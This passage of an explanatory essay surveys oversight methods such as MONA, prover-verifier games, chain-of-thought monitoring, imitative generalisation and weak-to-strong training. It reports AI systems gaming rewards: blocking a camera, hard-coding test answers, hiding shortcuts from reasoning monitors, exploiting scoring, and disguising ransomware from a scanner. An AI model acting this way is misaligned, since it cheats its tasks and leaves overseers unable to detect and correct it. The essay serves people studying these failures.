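Developers could also compromise by training an AI to look a few steps ahead. The researchers tried this in a simple simulated world where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Only the agents that looked more than one step ahead learned this trick. But the less accurate the overseer's forecasts were, the further ahead agents had to look to do the task well.

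MONA doesn't help with tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Flattering a user is another one-step trick. So the overseer has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge, which may be hard when a single step is a thousand-page argument.

### Training a model to write solutions people can check

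Another approach lets a model find its answer by any method but trains it to write a solution that a weaker reader can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, tried this with grade-school mathematics problems.

They first showed what happens without such training by rewarding a model only for correct final answers. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably but became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

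The remedy uses a large model, the "prover", and a much smaller one, the "verifier". The prover plays two roles. In its helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role it tries to write *wrong* solutions that convince the verifier. Each round goes like this:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
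2. They train the prover against that verifier, assigning it one of the two roles at random for each problem.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material and start again.

Suppose that the verifier's score for a solution is 0.8 above its average for that problem. The prover's reward is then

| Role | Solution is correct | Solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
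| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

If the verifier rates the solution as less convincing than average, the reward is −1 in both roles. The sneaky role trains the verifier to spot subtle mistakes, and the helpful role has to produce solutions that the verifier can distinguish from convincing but incorrect ones.

The prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. Early sneaky solutions were full of obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though only a small model had checked solutions during training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. A pilot study, which the researchers considered flawed, suggested that sneaky solutions became harder for people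 to catch.

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to give reasoning people can follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% with this training and 80% for the model trained only on correctness. A drop that large would rule out the method for most commercial uses.

The gap in ability between the prover and the verifier also mattered. Training went well when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. With 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. This suggests that people may struggle to check systems far more capable than they are, though Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that different settings would have helped.

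### Separating the solver from the writer

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They trained a "solver" only to get the right answer, then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. The translator also had a sneaky role, as in the original method.

| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
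|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained by a version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The result is promising, but the experiment was small and the models were tiny by today's standards. Nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee noticed only that the translations became shorter and better organised. The tax in the older method may also have arisen because the prover had no chance to think before writing its solution.

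The translator has to write up the solver's many wrong answers too, so the verifier still has to catch them. Both methods also need training problems with known answers, so people would have to hope that a verifier trained on school mathematics still worked on questions nobody can answer.

These solutions may not show how the model reached its answer, because it could guess the answer and then write a clean argument for it. As with a Lean proof, that is acceptable if people only want to know whether the answer is right, but not if they want to know what the AI was trying to do.

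### When training rewards the look of reasoning

Developers often read a model's reasoning trace to find out what it is trying to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, calls this a new but fragile opportunity. Monitors can look in the trace for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they will miss some. Penalising a model whenever its trace contains something bad can remove this evidence without changing the behaviour.

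*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning as well. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but of the shortcuts the model took, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during training. If these signs are a good measure of the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the totals were roughly:

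| | Shortcuts | Mentioned in the trace | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| End of training | 126 | 80 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled. Someone who only counted suspicious words in the traces would have thought the model was improving.

The penalty seems to have caused the fall in mentions, because mentions stayed about the same in a similar run where the grader couldn't see the traces. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

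The incentive is simple. Training favours a forbidden shortcut whenever

gain from the shortcut > chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose a shortcut adds 1 point to a model's score and the penalty for being caught is 3. If the monitor catches half of all shortcuts, the average penalty is 1.5 points, which is more than the model gains. If the model learns to write so that the monitor catches only a fifth, the average penalty falls to 0.6 and taking shortcuts raises its score. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) makes a general version of this argument and concludes that, with an imperfect monitor, more training can make a system less safe.

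Prover-verifier training is less exposed to this problem because it rewards a solution for being correct as well as convincing. Kim and Lee's separate translator has the further advantage that developers could train it to write clearly and leave the solver's trace alone, so that the trace remains useful as evidence.

But leaving traces alone doesn't guarantee that they will stay informative. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. If a model can solve a problem without writing much down, a rule against penalising its trace won't reveal the rest of its reasoning.

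### Searching for an explanation that people can use

A reasoning trace or written solution can differ from the process that produced the answer. Imitative generalisation, which Paul Christiano proposed and Beth Barnes later explained and developed, avoids this problem by having people use the explanation to produce the answers.

In the standard example, we have labelled photos of many dog breeds, and all the huskies happen to be standing on snow. We want to label a new set of photos in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that a photo with a white bottom half shows a husky. This rule fits the old photos but will fail on the new ones. Even a person who had never heard of huskies would find the rule strange.

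The method searches for a text, z, that tells people how to label the photos. It looks for the z with the highest value of

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where

- **x** is a photo and **y** is its correct label;
- **prior(z)** is how likely people think z is to be true before they see the labelled photos;
- **P(y | x, z)** is the probability that people give to the correct label when they have the photo and z;
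- **Σ** means adding up over all the labelled photos.

People can't rate every possible text, so networks learn to predict their ratings. Suppose that there are 20 photos of huskies and that either rule leads people to give the correct label a probability of 90%. Using natural logarithms and made-up priors:

| z | Prior | Log prior | Fit to 20 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −2.1 | −6.7 |
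| "If the bottom half of the photo is white, it shows a husky" | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −2.1 | −15.9 |

The sensible rule is chosen because the prior favors it. People then use it to label some of the new photos, including huskies on grass, and a network learns to label the rest as they would. The network therefore handles only the kind of photo it learned from, as the PAC guarantee requires. People handle the change from snow to grass by applying the rule, and the network only saves them the time of labeling every photo themselves.

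However, a small difference in fit can outweigh the prior if there are enough photos. If the snow rule fitted slightly better, so that people gave the correct label 95% probability instead of 90%, it would gain about 0.054 per photo and overtake the sensible rule after about 170 photos. People's priors can also be poor, which is one reason they do experiments. The method works best when people can judge well which rules are plausible and the data can't separate the sensible rule from the silly one.

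An AI that is asked for a prediction plus an explanation, and penalised if the explanation sounds suspicious, could predict by one method and explain by another. Imitative generalisation instead gives a low score to any explanation z that doesn't help people predict correctly.

### When the explanation is too large or too strange

This method would be useful in cases larger than the husky example, where a network has learned from more data than people could ever read. The best z might then be enormous. A z with a million claims about the economy would take years to read, and people couldn't judge how likely the claims were to all be true. Debate might help people consult the relevant parts, but the method would then have debate's problems too.

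The best z could also be too strange for people to use. A blind person who had to label photos from written instructions would need text explaining how to find edges from the brightness of individual pixels, then how to find ears from edges, and that text would be nearly useless. Much of what networks learn may be just as hard to explain usefully to anyone, as some of AlphaZero's chess concepts seem to be.

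One possible solution is for z to include a network with labels on its parts, such as "this part detects pointed ears". The blind person could then run the ear detector without understanding how it works. But the labels might be wrong, since z would fit the old photos just as well if it called a snow detector a "husky detector". People could catch this mistake if they noticed that ears and fur had no effect on the detector, but they might miss a similar one in a network that handled unfamiliar concepts.

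Nobody has shown how to write a z that holds what a network knows and is still clear enough for people to judge. Restricting z to what people can read leaves out everything that doesn't fit, but if z grows beyond that, developers lose the protection of people's judgement. The proposal is therefore a research direction and not yet a method a company could use.

### Weak teachers and strong students

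Weak-to-strong generalisation does without explanations altogether. A weak supervisor labels examples, making some mistakes, and a strong model learns from the labels. The hope is that the strong model will do the task better than its teacher. Researchers measure success by the share of the gap it closes:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The "best score" is the score the same strong model gets when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

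In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a GPT-2-level model to supervise a GPT-4-level one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, even though it was trained to match the weaker model's labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops one explanation, that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only draw it out. Similarly, a tourist who confuses some crows with ravens can still make clear to an ornithologist that the task is to name birds.

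The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, especially the consistent ones. More labels may make this worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites a large study in which adding examples from the weak teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that early methods left a persistent gap between these students and models that learned from correct labels. It tries to close that gap by learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

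The best recent result came from AI models doing the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's score and the best score. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. If the teacher scored 60% and the best score were 80%, the people's result would be 64.6% and Claude's would be 79.4%.

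This is impressive, but the student and teacher were both small models. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the AIs doing the research exploited the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated.

The AI researchers needed correct labels to score their methods, but developers don't have such labels for questions nobody can answer.

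### What each method asks of people

| Method | What people have to understand | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based training | What counts as a good result | Protection from errors and tricks that the score misses |
| MONA | Why each step looks useful in advance | Good strategies that no overseer would have predicted |
| Prover-verifier training | The written solution | Some accuracy, unless a separate translator works at scale |
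| Imitative generalisation | The explanation, well enough to judge and use it | Knowledge that nobody can put in a usable form |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Enough about the task to give roughly correct labels | Any way to check an answer that goes beyond the labels |

Developers can use different methods for different tasks. If a good check exists, restricting a system to reasoning people understand limits its performance a lot and adds little protection. An AI that writes Lean proofs of a carefully vetted statement can use reasoning nobody follows, because Lean's kernel will reject a bad proof. The same freedom would be reckless for an AI that plans a city's flood barriers, because the score for a plan would leave out much of what residents care about and a mistake might stay hidden for fifty years. Step-by-step approval could make the plan less clever, but engineers would at least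 have a reason to endorse each part before construction began.

A single project could also combine methods. One AI could search freely for new barrier designs inside a simulator, and another could write an argument for the best design that engineers can check. The engineers would then approve or reject the design without treating the simulator's score as proof. They might still reject a good design because it looks like a mistake, as AlphaGo's move 37 did to experts, and nobody would find out how well it would have worked.

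Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, but expected monitoring to stop working as systems learned to avoid detection. In their example, an AI rewarded for making money discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A simple scanner would catch the malicious code the first time. If developers then penalised the AI in ordinary training for setting off the scanner, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognised it.
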